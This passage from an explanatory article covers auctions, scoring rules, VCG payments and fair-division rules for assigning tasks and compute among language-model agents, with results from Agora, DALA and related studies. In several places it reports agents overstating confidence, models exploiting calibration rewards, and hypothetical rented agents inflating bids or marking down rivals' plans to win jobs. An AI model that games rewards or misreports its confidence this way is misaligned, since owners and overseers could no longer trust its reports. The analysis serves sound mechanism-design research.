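Suppose *γ* is 1, and a strong agent has a corrected confidence of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8, while a weak agent has a corrected confidence of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2. The strong agent wins by 0.82 to 0.78 when *β* is 0.1, but the weak agent wins by 0.7 to 0.5 when *β* is 0.5. Lowering *γ* makes differences between confident agents count for less. At *γ* = 0.5, the gap between confidences of 0.95 and 0.99 adds only 0.02 to the score, down from 0.04.

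For the main results, Zhou and colleagues set *β* to 0.001. Cost can then lower a bid by at most 0.001, so in practice the agent with the highest corrected confidence wins. The table compares Agora with routers and with cascades, which start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one if the answer looks unreliable. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions in many subjects, and SciCode tests scientific programming.

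| Method | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | SciCode (subproblems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 89.5% | 68.1% | 44.2% |
| Agora | 93.3% | 71.9% | 44.4% |
| AdaptiveLLM (router) | 86.7% | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 76.7% | 68.3% | 43.0% |
| Consistency cascade | 89.5% | 67.0% | 45.4% |
| FrugalGPT (cascade) | 86.7% | 66.7% | 44.4% |

The AIME result is weak evidence of an improvement. Each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.33 points, so Agora's lead of 3.8 points over the stronger model is about one problem. The 89.5% also comes from an evaluation by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, and not from a run under the same conditions. On SciCode, Agora shows practically no gain, and the consistency cascade does better.

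MMLU-Pro is a better test, with 2,000 questions, but the auction accounts for only part of the 3.8-point gain there. Planning alone raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.0%. Agora's 71.9% also depends on telling the system which of its earlier answers were right, which a user usually can't do. Without this feedback, Agora scored 70.7%, so the auction added 0.7 points to the gain from planning.

Agora helps most when the agents have different strengths. In SPIQA, a set of questions about figures and tables in scientific papers, a system has to find the right figure and then reason about it. Of the two models in the pool, Grok was better at finding the figure (85% against 67%) and Qwen was better at reasoning. The auction assigned Grok 81% of the search tasks and Qwen about a third of the reasoning tasks, mainly the harder ones. On the strictest measure, Agora scored 56.9%, compared with 48.2% for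 the better single model.

Even so, a simple router that looks up the most similar past question came close to Agora on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. The router scored 54.1 and Agora scored 54.3.

### Overconfident bids

An auction tends to select bidders whose errors make their bids more attractive. In the simulation by Fradkin and Krishnan, Gemini 3 Pro Preview won far more often than GPT-5.2, although the two were equally successful at the tasks. When the more confident of two agents is the less capable one, the auction does worse than choosing between them at random. In *Agora*, the auction with uncorrected confidence scored 49.3% on MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with pictures, while the better single model scored 53.3%. Correcting the confidence raised the auction's score to 55.3%.

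An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual way to calibrate an agent is to compare its past reports with the results. If an agent has reported 0.9 confidence on 200 tasks and succeeded on 120 of them, the calibrator replaces its next 0.9 with 0.6. Agora's calibrator does this separately for groups of similar tasks, using public benchmarks with known answers. For Grok 4.1, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 22 percentage points to 2.

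The errors that need correcting are large, even in capable models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to judge patches that an agent on the same model had written for 100 difficult software tasks. Agents based on Gemini 3 Pro expected 77% of the patches to work, but 22% did. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

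But calibration cannot add information that an agent's reports don't contain. If an agent succeeds 35% of the time and reports 0.35 on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for telling one task from another. An auction among such agents would send every task to the same agent, which the owner could have chosen without an auction. For the auction to do better, agents need to report higher confidence on the tasks they will solve.

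Kaddour and colleagues measured the probability that a task the agent solved had received a higher estimate than a task it failed, where 0.5 is chance. For estimates made before starting work, which an auction needs, the probability was 0.64 for Claude, 0.62 for GPT and 0.53 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, even the Claude and GPT results could be close to chance. A simple rescaling of GPT's estimates for finished patches cut their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it left their order unchanged, so it doesn't help to tell good patches from bad ones.

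Some of the information in confidence reports is also about how easy the task is, which doesn't help an auction choose between agents if they all find the same tasks easy. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small untrained agents on simulated household tasks. In the first few steps, their confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones well, with a score of about 0.83 on the same scale. Among repeated attempts at a single task, it hardly distinguished successes from failures (0.61 and 0.46 for two agents).

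### Auctions without payments

SALE and Agora take prices from a list, so agents don't name their own, and the winner gets the work but no payment. Truthfulness theorems compare the profits a bidder would make from different reports, so they don't apply to systems where bidders make no profit. SALE and Agora are therefore routers that use the agents' own reports, and "auction" describes only how they compare bids. The agents of Gemp and colleagues do bid for a profit.

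The lack of payments may not matter when all the agents have the same owner. An agent that gains nothing by winning has no reason to exaggerate, so its overconfidence is a measurement error that the owner can estimate from past results and subtract.

Both systems would be easy to exploit if the agents were rented from firms. In SALE, a firm could train its agent to write short plans that the jury rates highly and to give rivals' plans low marks. In Agora, a firm could have its agent report its confidence honestly for a while, then inflate it only on the most profitable jobs. The calibrator would correct for the change only after those jobs had failed. Always reporting a confidence of 1 would not work for long, because the calibrator would soon replace every 1 with the agent's average success rate.

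### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule makes honest confidence the best report. It assigns a penalty based on the stated confidence and the actual result, in such a way that the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, (*q* − *r*)², where *q* is the reported confidence and *r* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true probability is *p*, the expected penalty is

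*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*. Coder B, with a 70% chance of success, expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and about 0.27 if it reports 0.95. Not every reasonable-looking penalty has this property. If the penalty were the distance between *q* and *r*, B would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would do best to claim that it is certain to succeed.

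Developers can build such a rule into training. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages a model to guess and gives it no reason to say when it is guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts the Brier score from this reward. A right answer with a confidence of 0.7 then scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong one scores −0.49. A model that is right with probability *p* and reports *p* as its confidence scores *p*² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

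Another proper rule, the log-loss, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This penalty has no upper limit, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a model could earn more by deliberately answering wrongly. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. With the Brier score, the honest model would earn 0.25 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited a related weakness in practice when the reward for a right answer varied with the stated confidence.

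A scoring rule alone does not ensure honest reports when the report also determines who gets the job. Suppose the shop hires the most confident coder for a fixed $8 and deducts the Brier score in dollars. Reporting 0.95 instead of 0.7 adds about 6 cents to the expected penalty for B's firm, but may win it a job that earns $5 in profit.

The second-score auction can discourage exaggerated claims if the payment depends on the result. Suppose the shop pays the winner $20 if the patch works and nothing if it fails, and charges it the runner-up's score either way. If all three coders are honest, A wins and is charged $11. It receives a net $9 when its patch works and pays $11 when it doesn't, for an average of $7, the same price as before. If B's firm claims a 95% chance of success, its score rises to 19 − 3 = 16 and it beats A's 12. But it then receives $20 only 70% of the time, pays $12 every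 time and spends $3 on the work, for an average loss of $1. The rule requires a reliable test of the patch and firms that can afford to pay when they fail. It also penalises honest mistakes. If B's agent sincerely believes its 95% estimate, the firm still loses $1 on average, so it has a reason to calibrate its agent before bidding.

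## Auctions for several items at once

The auctions described so far give one task to one agent. A team often has several items to hand out at once, and an item's value to an agent can depend on whether the agent also gets the others.

Suppose the shop holds separate second-price auctions for two hours on its test server. Coder A needs both hours to test a rewrite, so the pair is worth $10 to it and a single hour is worth nothing. The hours are complements for A, which means they are worth more together than separately. B would pay $4 for the first hour and C would pay $7 for the second. If A bids $5 for each hour, it wins the first for $4, loses the second to C, and has paid for an hour it can't use. Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2022), in *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice*, call this danger "exposure risk". If A bids a cautious $3 for each hour, it loses both, even on a night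 when C would pay only $4 and A should get the pair.

A shared budget causes a similar problem. Suppose the coders may send the planner messages of 100 tokens in total. A's message takes 60 tokens and is worth 10 points, B's takes 50 and is worth 8, and C's takes 50 and is worth 7. If the planner sells turns one at a time to the highest bidder, A goes first and leaves 40 tokens, too few for either of the others. The total value is 10, although B's and C's messages would have fit within the budget and been worth 15 together. Ranking the messages by value per token doesn't help, because A still comes first.

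### Package bids and the choice of winners

A combinatorial auction accepts bids on sets of items, or packages, and chooses all the winners together. A can then bid $10 for the two hours as a pair, and the shop compares this with the $11 that B and C offer between them. In practice, the package price and the total of the separate prices can be far apart. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues describe a 1922 auction of 70 residential sites in Alameda, California, which raised about $164,000 when bidders bought the sites individually. After an appeal, the seller accepted $350,000 for all of them together. Combinatorial auctions also work inside a single organisation, as at Google, where product groups have used a virtual currency to bid for cloud computing resources.

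The rules have to state whether a bidder can win more than one of its bids. Sandholm's *Optimal Winner Determination Algorithms* describes an agent that would pay $4 for an umbrella, $5 for a raincoat and $7 for both. If the auctioneer may accept any combination of bids, it can sell the agent the two items separately for $9. Under XOR ("exclusive or") bidding, the auctioneer accepts at most one bid from each bidder, so the agent can state exactly what every package is worth to it. But the agent may then have to bid on up to 2ⁿ − 1 packages for *n* items, or 1,023 packages for ten items.

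Choosing the winners is known as the winner-determination problem. Let *p*ⱼ be the price offered in bid *j*, and let *x*ⱼ be 1 if the auctioneer accepts the bid and 0 if it doesn't. The auctioneer maximises

*p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

on the condition that no item appears in more than one accepted bid. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and the time needed can grow exponentially. *Opportunity Cost Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions* explains the difficulty by relating it to a standard problem about networks. Draw a point for each bid, connect two points if their bids share an item, and look for the most valuable set of points with no connections among them. Even a good approximation to the best set is NP-hard to find in general.

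Typical cases are much easier than the worst ones. Sandholm reported in the mid-2000s that when bids had a realistic structure, programs found the exact optimum for hundreds or thousands of items and tens of thousands of bids within seconds. On deliberately hard cases, in which every bid was for five random items at the same price, they could solve auctions with only tens of items and hundreds of bids in a minute. In *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions* (2026), a commercial solver took 4.5 seconds to find a solution for 512 items and 2,000 bids and prove it optimal.

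A team of agents rarely has a problem of that size. The token example is a knapsack problem, in which a planner chooses the most valuable set of messages that fits a fixed budget. This is also NP-hard in general, but a standard method solves it in a number of steps proportional to the messages times the budget. For ten messages and 2,000 tokens, that is about 20,000 steps, which is a trivial amount of computing. Working out what each package is worth is likely to take the agents far more.

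### The VCG payment

The second-price rule for a single item extends to packages through the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG. The auctioneer chooses the outcome with the greatest total reported value and charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the others. For agent *i* the payment is

*p*ᵢ = (max over *x* of Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*)) − Σ *v*ⱼ(*y*)

where *y* is the chosen outcome, *x* is any possible outcome, and both sums run over every agent *j* except *i*. The first term is the most the others could have had without agent *i*, and the second is what they actually get.

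In the token example, B and C win with a total of 15. Without B, the best choice would be A's message, worth 10. With B, the others get only C's 7, so B pays 10 − 7 = 3. Without C, the best choice would again be A's message. With C, the others get B's 8, so C pays 10 − 8 = 2. Each winner gains 5 points after payment.

The rule is truthful because it gives each agent the same aim as the auctioneer. B's gain is the value of its own message plus the value the others get, minus a term that B's report can't affect. The auctioneer maximises the total of the reported values. If B reports its true value, this total is the part of its gain that B can influence, so no other report can leave B better off. In the example, B wins with any report above 3 and always pays 3. If its message were worth only 2, B could win by reporting 4 but would lose a point.

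This argument fails if the auctioneer chooses a good outcome instead of the best one. Suppose the planner picks the message with the highest reported value first, then the next highest that fits, and uses the same shortcut to compute VCG payments. With honest reports, A wins and B gets nothing. If B reports 11 instead of 8, the planner picks B, then C, and charges B 10 − 7 = 3 for a message worth 8, so B gains 5 points by lying. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, describe the need for exact optima as the main obstacle to using VCG on complex problems. The auctioneer also has to solve the problem once with everyone present and once more for each winner, with that winner left out.

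### Low prices, collusion and false names

In the token example, B and C pay 5 in total, although A offered up to 10 for fewer tokens. A could approach the planner afterwards and offer 8, which would leave them both better off. In cooperative game theory terms, the auction's outcome is not in the core. Adding a bidder can even lower the planner's income. Without C, A would win and pay 8, but with C the planner receives only 5.

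*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by Ausubel and Milgrom, gives a starker example. One company would pay up to $2 billion for two radio licences together, and two others would each pay up to $2 billion for one. The two smaller buyers win and pay nothing, because the other bidders as a group would be no better off if either one dropped out. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) reports that some winners in the American spectrum auction that ended in 2017 also paid nothing for certain packages, despite competitive bids from the losers.

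Ausubel and Milgrom report that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only payment rule that is truthful, is always efficient and takes no money from losers, so a seller who raised its prices would have to give up at least one of these properties. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and other countries have instead sold radio spectrum with core-selecting auctions, which raise prices until no group of bidders can offer the seller a better deal. In the token example, B and C would have to pay at least 10 between them. One common version splits the missing 5 points equally, so B pays 5.5 and C pays 4.5. But if B reports 6 instead of 8, its price falls to 4.5 and C's rises to 5.5, so the auction isn't truthful.

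Low prices also make collusion attractive. Suppose B's message is worth only 4 and C's only 3, so A's 10 should win. If B and C both report 10, they win together and pay nothing, because either could leave without making the others better off. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that this is unusual, since bidders who should lose a second-price auction for one item can't profit from such a plan. They would have to pay the honest winner's bid.

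A single bidder can do the same under two names. In an example from *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002), a bidder values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival will pay up to 12 for the pair but nothing for either item alone. Under one name, the bidder wins both items and pays 12. If it registers twice and bids 7 for a different item under each name, it still wins both, but each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10.

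Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction can be efficient and truthful and also rule out gains from false names. Their argument works with the same numbers:

1. Suppose two real bidders each want a different item at 7, against the rival's 12 for the pair. They win, and neither can pay much more than 5, because each would still win if it reported just over 5, and the auction never charges a bidder more than it reports.
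2. A single bidder that values each item at 7 must therefore also get the pair for about 10. Otherwise it would register twice.
3. A bidder that values each item at 5.50 should lose to the rival, by 11 to 12. But it can claim a value of 7 for each item, win the pair for about 10 and gain a point. The auction is therefore not truthful.

False names are a particular danger with AI agents. Yokoo and colleagues worried about people with several e-mail addresses, and a firm can just as easily start ten copies of a coding agent.

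These weaknesses disappear when the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduces demand for another. For example, the planner could sell turns of a fixed length to agents that gain less from each additional turn than from the one before. Selling individual tokens is riskier because an agent that needs 60 tokens for a whole message gains nothing from 59, which makes the tokens complements.

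Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, wrote that he knew of nobody who had run a general VCG auction in real commerce. (Facebook has since used one to sell advertising.) Several of his reasons apply to agents:

- Estimating values takes effort. An agent may have to spend tokens to find out what a package is worth, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how strong its rivals are.
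- Bidders may have spending limits. Rothkopf advised a company that valued a radio licence at $85 million but could finance a bid of only $65 million. VCG is not truthful for bidders in this position.
- A series of truthful auctions may not be truthful as a whole. If a buyer needs one ton of sand by Wednesday and sellers hold auctions on Monday and Tuesday, its best bid on Monday depends on the price it expects on Tuesday.
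- The auctioneer can cheat. If the two highest bids for an item are $15 and $10, a fake bid of $14 raises the winner's payment by $4.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) adds the objection that VCG assumes fixed preferences, whereas a language-model agent's preferences depend on its prompt. However, the standard proof holds for any preferences that stay the same from the bid to the outcome. The owner's preferences can meet this condition even if the agent's don't.

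Most of these problems matter less when all the agents have a single owner. The shop knows how many agents it is running, and it loses nothing if its own agents pay it too little. Estimating values still takes effort, and the main benefit of the auction is a better choice of winners.

### DALA: bidding for a turn to speak

Fan and colleagues apply these ideas in DALA, a system presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. When agents discuss a problem freely, one agent uses tokens to write each message and the others use more tokens to read it. DALA makes the agents compete for a limited number of tokens in each round.

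Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much the team would benefit from it. The agent's bid is

*b* = max(0, (*v* − *m*) / (*sL*))

where *v* is the predicted value, *L* is the length of the message in tokens, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the values of all messages in the round. A tiny constant added to *s* prevents division by zero. The bid also determines the form of the message. An agent in the top third of the positive range sends the full text, one in the middle third sends a summary, and one in the lowest third sends only keywords. An agent whose message is of average value or below stays silent.

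DALA then solves a knapsack problem to find the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits the round's budget. Unused tokens carry over, since each round's budget is the remaining total divided by the number of rounds left, up to a fixed cap. DALA also computes a VCG payment for each winner. In training, an agent's reward is

*r* = *α*Δ − *βp*

where Δ is the team's progress on the task, *p* is the agent's payment if it wins, and *α* and *β* are weights. The whole team shares the reward for progress, but only the winners pay. For benchmarks without a training set, Fan and colleagues trained the system on 2% of the problems and tested it on the rest.

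All the agents ran on a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Fan and colleagues split the information for each problem among the agents so that none could solve it alone, which makes the choice of messages especially important. The table shows results on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). AgentPrune-R removes communication links between agents. LLM-Debate, PHP and DyLAN are other methods that use several agents or several rounds of answers.

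| Method | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALA | 84.3% | 0.38 million | 96.2% | 6.2 million |
| AgentPrune-R | 84.0% | 0.96 million | 95.8% | 7.5 million |
| LLM-Debate | 83.7% | 1.5 million | 90.2% | 22 million |
| PHP | 83.4% | 2.6 million | 92.5% | 26 million |
| DyLAN | 80.2% | 1.2 million | 88.2% | 14 million |
| Single agent | 82.1% | 0.15 million | 85.4% | 3.5 million |

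DALA had the highest accuracy on all seven benchmarks in the study, but its lead over AgentPrune-R was mostly below one percentage point. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the lead of 0.9 points is one or two problems. The token savings were clearer, with DALA using 60% fewer tokens than AgentPrune-R on MMLU and 17% fewer on GSM8K. (Fan and colleagues also give a lower figure for MMLU, 0.18 million tokens, which fits the averages in their next experiment better.) A single agent still used by far the fewest tokens, and on MMLU it was only about two points less accurate than DALA.

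The agents also adapted to the token budget. With 100,000 tokens for all of MMLU, they sent the full text 2.1% of the time and keywords 48.9% of the time in science and technology subjects. With a million tokens, they sent the full text nearly half the time in the humanities.

Fan and colleagues then removed one part at a time. The last column is the average number of tokens over the two benchmarks.

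| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DALA | 84.3% | 96.2% | 3.22 million |
| Simple formula instead of learned values | 75.8% | 86.4% | 4.13 million |
| Value not divided by length | 79.2% | 89.8% | 4.91 million |
| Full text or silence only | 79.8% | 91.0% | 4.49 million |
| Fixed budget per round | 80.7% | 91.3% | 3.65 million |
| No payment in the reward | 77.5% | 88.3% | 6.23 million |

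The learned values mattered most for accuracy, and without the payment the agents used almost twice as many tokens. On MMLU, every reduced version did worse than a single agent, so the team's gain depends on all the parts. But no version replaced the VCG payment with a simpler charge, such as a fixed price per token. The experiment therefore supports charging agents for speaking but provides no evidence that the charge has to be VCG.

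### Whether DALA is truthful

Fan and colleagues write that the VCG payment makes truthful bidding the best strategy for every agent, but the theorem doesn't apply to DALA because an agent's report also changes the other agents' bids. Suppose three messages of equal length are worth 10, 8 and 3, and only one fits the budget. The mean is 7, so the first agent has the highest bid and wins. If the second agent reports 20 instead of 8, the mean rises to 11 and the first agent's bid falls to zero. The second agent then wins and pays nothing, whereas in a proper VCG auction it would have paid 10 for a message worth 8.

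Subtracting the mean causes problems even when every agent is honest. If three agents hold equally valuable parts of the answer, all their messages are exactly average, so all three bid zero and stay silent. A network's predictions will rarely tie exactly, but without a tie at least one agent is always below average, and it has to stay silent even if its message is useful and the budget has room for it.

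The bids also measure the wrong quantity for a knapsack problem, because they divide by message length, which the budget limit already takes into account. Suppose three messages are worth 10, 8 and 1, their lengths are 100, 10 and 10 tokens, and the budget is 100 tokens. The mean value is 6.33 and the standard deviation is 3.86, which gives bids of about 0.010, 0.043 and 0. DALA picks the message worth 8, but the best choice is the message worth 10, since the other two together are worth only 9.

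Picking the short message could make sense if the 90 tokens it saves are useful in later rounds, but then the bid should subtract a price for each token instead of dividing by length. At 0.05 points per token, the long message scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the short one scores 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. The third message scores 0.5 and is also sent. If tokens are plentiful in later rounds, the price falls and the long message wins, whereas DALA's formula favours the short one in either case.

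None of this undermines the measured savings. DALA's agents all have one owner, and a network trained to predict the team's success computes their bids, so they have little opportunity to cheat. Once training ends, the VCG payments no longer affect the agents. DALA is best understood as a learned filter for messages, and its results suggest that such a filter can save many tokens without losing accuracy. It is unclear how much newer models would gain.

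An auction for rented agents would need a different design. The shop could have agents bid the full value of a message, charge their owners real money, and either drop the normalisation or take the mean and standard deviation from earlier rounds. It would also have to decide whose value the bids should reflect. VCG assumes bidders report what an outcome is worth to themselves, but a useful message mainly benefits the team that reads it. An outside firm has no reason to pay for the chance to help unless the shop pays it for the help.

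## Dividing compute and budgets fairly

A planner can split processor time, memory, token budgets and rate limits (caps on how much an account may use per minute) in any proportion, unlike a repair, which has to be assigned whole. Every agent can then have a share, and the shop may not need prices, but it does need a standard for judging a division.

Research on fair division uses three main standards. A division among *n* agents is proportional if each agent gets at least 1/*n* of the value it would get from having everything. It is envy-free if no agent would rather have another agent's share. It is Pareto efficient if no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Pareto efficiency does not require the greatest total value. Giving everything to coder A is Pareto efficient as long as A can use it all, even if coder B would gain more from it.

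Splitting every resource equally among agents is proportional and envy-free but often wasteful. If agent A mainly needs memory and agent B mainly needs processors, both would gain if A traded some of its processors for some of B's memory.

None of the three standards requires comparing one agent's gains with another's, so a rule can meet them without money. This is useful when agents with different owners share a machine. A single owner has less reason to care about envy among its agents and would rather put resources where they produce the most. It may still want a fair rule because the rule is simple and stops one agent from starving the others.

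### Dominant resource fairness

Many computer systems divide a single resource using max-min fairness. Each agent gets an equal share, and if one needs less, the others split what it leaves. For example, if one of three coding agents needs only 20% of the token budget, the other two get 40% each. An agent that asks for more than it needs gets nothing extra that it can use.

The meaning of an equal share is less clear when there are several resources to divide. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed an answer that *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) describes as widely adopted in cluster computing.

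An obvious alternative is to add up each user's percentages of the different resources and equalise the totals, but this can leave a user worse off than if it took an equal part of the cluster and stopped sharing. Ghodsi and colleagues give an example with two users and a cluster of 70 processors and 70 GB of memory. The first user needs 2 processors and 2 GB per task, and the second needs 1 processor and 2 GB. Equal totals give the first user 15 tasks and the second 20, but the first could run 17.5 tasks on its own half of the cluster.

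Dominant resource fairness (DRF) compares users only by their share of their dominant resource, which is the resource they need the largest fraction of. In the standard example, a system has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. DRF gives A the same share of the memory as it gives B of the processors, and makes that share as large as possible.

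Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a short formula for the share:

*x* = 1 / (max over *r* of Σ *d*ᵢᵣ)

Here *d*ᵢᵣ is the fraction of resource *r* that user *i* needs, divided by the fraction it needs of its dominant resource, and the sum runs over all users. For processors the sum is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, and for memory it is 1 + 1/6 = 7/6. The larger sum is 3/2, so *x* is 2/3. A gets 12 GB and 3 processors, enough for three tasks. B gets 6 processors and 2 GB, enough for two tasks.

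A scheduler can reach the same result without the formula by always giving the next task to the user with the smallest dominant share. If A goes first, its share rises to 2/9. B's then rises to 3/9, A's to 4/9, B's to 6/9 and A's to 6/9, at which point all the processors are in use.

The division meets all three standards. A and B each run more tasks than they could with half of everything, which would let A run only 2.25 and B only 1.5. Neither would gain by swapping shares, since A could run only half a task with B's share and B only one with A's. Neither can use the remaining 4 GB, because no processors are left.

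DRF is also truthful, meaning that users cannot gain by misreporting their needs. If A claims to need 2 processors per task instead of 1, the common share falls to 1/2, and A gets 9 GB, enough for 2.25 tasks instead of 3. Truthfulness matters in practice because users do exploit schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, for example 80% of the time. To qualify, some users ran programs that did nothing but keep the processor busy.

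The same arithmetic works for rate limits. Suppose an account with a model provider allows 900 requests and 1.8 million tokens a minute. Each step of a research agent takes one request and 4,000 tokens, and each step of a tester takes three requests and 1,000 tokens. DRF allows the research agent 300 steps a minute and the tester 200.

The theory assumes that users need resources in fixed proportions. This is less realistic for agents, because a coding agent that runs short of tokens can read fewer files and write a slightly worse patch. The theory also assumes that half the resources complete half a task. If two agents each need a whole processor and there is only one, giving it to either agent creates envy, and leaving it idle is wasteful. Parkes and colleagues prove that with indivisible tasks, no truthful rule can be Pareto efficient and also guarantee everyone at least the value of an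 equal split.

Fairness can also reduce the total benefit to the agents. Suppose nine agents need processors and memory in equal proportions, a tenth needs only processors and an eleventh only memory. DRF gives each agent 1/10 of what it needs most, for a total of 1.1. Giving all the processors to the tenth agent and all the memory to the eleventh would yield a total of 2. With *m* resources, DRF can produce as little as about 1/*m* of the best total. Parkes and colleagues show that the same is true of any rule that is truthful, or envy-free, or at least as good for everyone as an equal split.

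*Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) objects that the economic models don't account for jobs arriving and finishing. A job with more resources finishes sooner and frees them for others, so a proof about one fixed set of users doesn't show whether a user can gain from a false claim over a whole day.

### A market with equal budgets

Another approach gives all agents equal amounts of artificial money and sets prices at which they together want to buy exactly what is available. In *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen trace the idea to Foley in 1967 and Varian in 1974. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin later based a theory of justice on a similar auction with equal endowments, and this idea also applies to agents acting for different users.

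The result is envy-free because all agents have the same budget and face the same prices. Each could have bought any other agent's bundle but chose its own. The result is also Pareto efficient. Suppose another division made agent A better off and nobody worse off. A's new bundle would have to cost more than its budget, or A would have bought it already. The others' new bundles would have to cost at least their budgets, or they could have afforded something better. Together the new bundles would cost more than everything on sale, which is impossible.

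In the example with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory, suppose A and B each have 90 points to spend. Supply matches demand at 18 points per processor and 1 point per GB. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which cost 18 + 4 = 22 points, so A runs 90/22 ≈ 4.09 tasks. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which cost 54 + 1 = 55 points, so B runs 90/55 ≈ 1.64 tasks. Unlike DRF, the market uses all the memory, because the low price encourages A to buy it.

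But B can manipulate these prices. If it claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, memory looks scarcer and its price rises to 2.5 points, while the price of a processor falls to 15. B wastes some points on memory it doesn't need but saves more on processors. The table shows how many tasks each user can actually run.

| Rule | A, honest reports | B, honest reports | A, if B claims 2 GB | B, if B claims 2 GB |
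|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| DRF | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Equal-budget market | 4.09 | 1.64 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

### The Kelly rule

Neither DRF nor a market with artificial money can tell that one agent's work is worth more than another's. For that, agents have to bid something they would rather keep. Under the Kelly rule, which the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed for network capacity in 1997, each agent submits a payment and receives a share in proportion to it. If three agents pay $3, $2 and $1 for an hour on the test server, they get 30, 20 and 10 minutes. In general, if the capacity is *C* and agent *i* pays *w*ᵢ, it receives

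*d*ᵢ = *Cw*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Every agent pays the same price per unit, which is the sum of the payments divided by *C*. If the agents treat this price as fixed, each buys until one more unit is worth exactly the price. The last unit is then worth the same to every buyer, so no transfer between them could raise the total value.

A large bidder will notice, however, that its own bid raises the price. In equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its bid alone, an agent that buys anything satisfies

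*u*′(*d*)(1 − *d*/*C*) = *p*

where *u*′(*d*) is the value of one more unit to the agent and *p* is the price. An agent with half the capacity therefore stops when another unit is worth twice the price, although someone with a lower value gets that unit instead.

Johari and Tsitsiklis prove in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (2004) that this restraint reduces total value by at most 25% of the greatest possible value. They show that the loss is largest when each agent values every unit equally, and when one agent has a high value per unit and many small agents have a lower one.

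Suppose the whole capacity is worth 1 to the large agent and *a* to any of the small ones. The small agents hardly affect the price, so they push it up to *a*. The large agent stops when 1 − *d* = *a*, which leaves it with 1 − *a* of the capacity and the others with *a*. The total value is

(1 − *a*) + *a*² = 1 − *a* + *a*²

This is lowest at *a* = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The best division would give everything to the large agent, for a value of 1.

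The bound also holds when agents bid for several resources at once. It holds only if each additional unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before, so it doesn't cover complements, such as the tokens of a single message. But the rule needs only one number from each agent, and the shop can compute the shares with a single division.

### Language-model agents under the Kelly rule

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how language models bid under this rule. The agents ran on Gemini Pro in separate sessions, so none could read another's reasoning or look up its values. They bid simultaneously, learned the result and bid again. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, the equilibrium bid is 0.5. Each then gets half the resource, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5.

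Agents converged to the equilibrium when they were prompted to maximise their profit in the current round and ignore the future. When prompted to maximise their total profit over several rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and their behaviour depended on their random first moves. When they had no information about the number of rounds, their play was unstable and varied from model to model.

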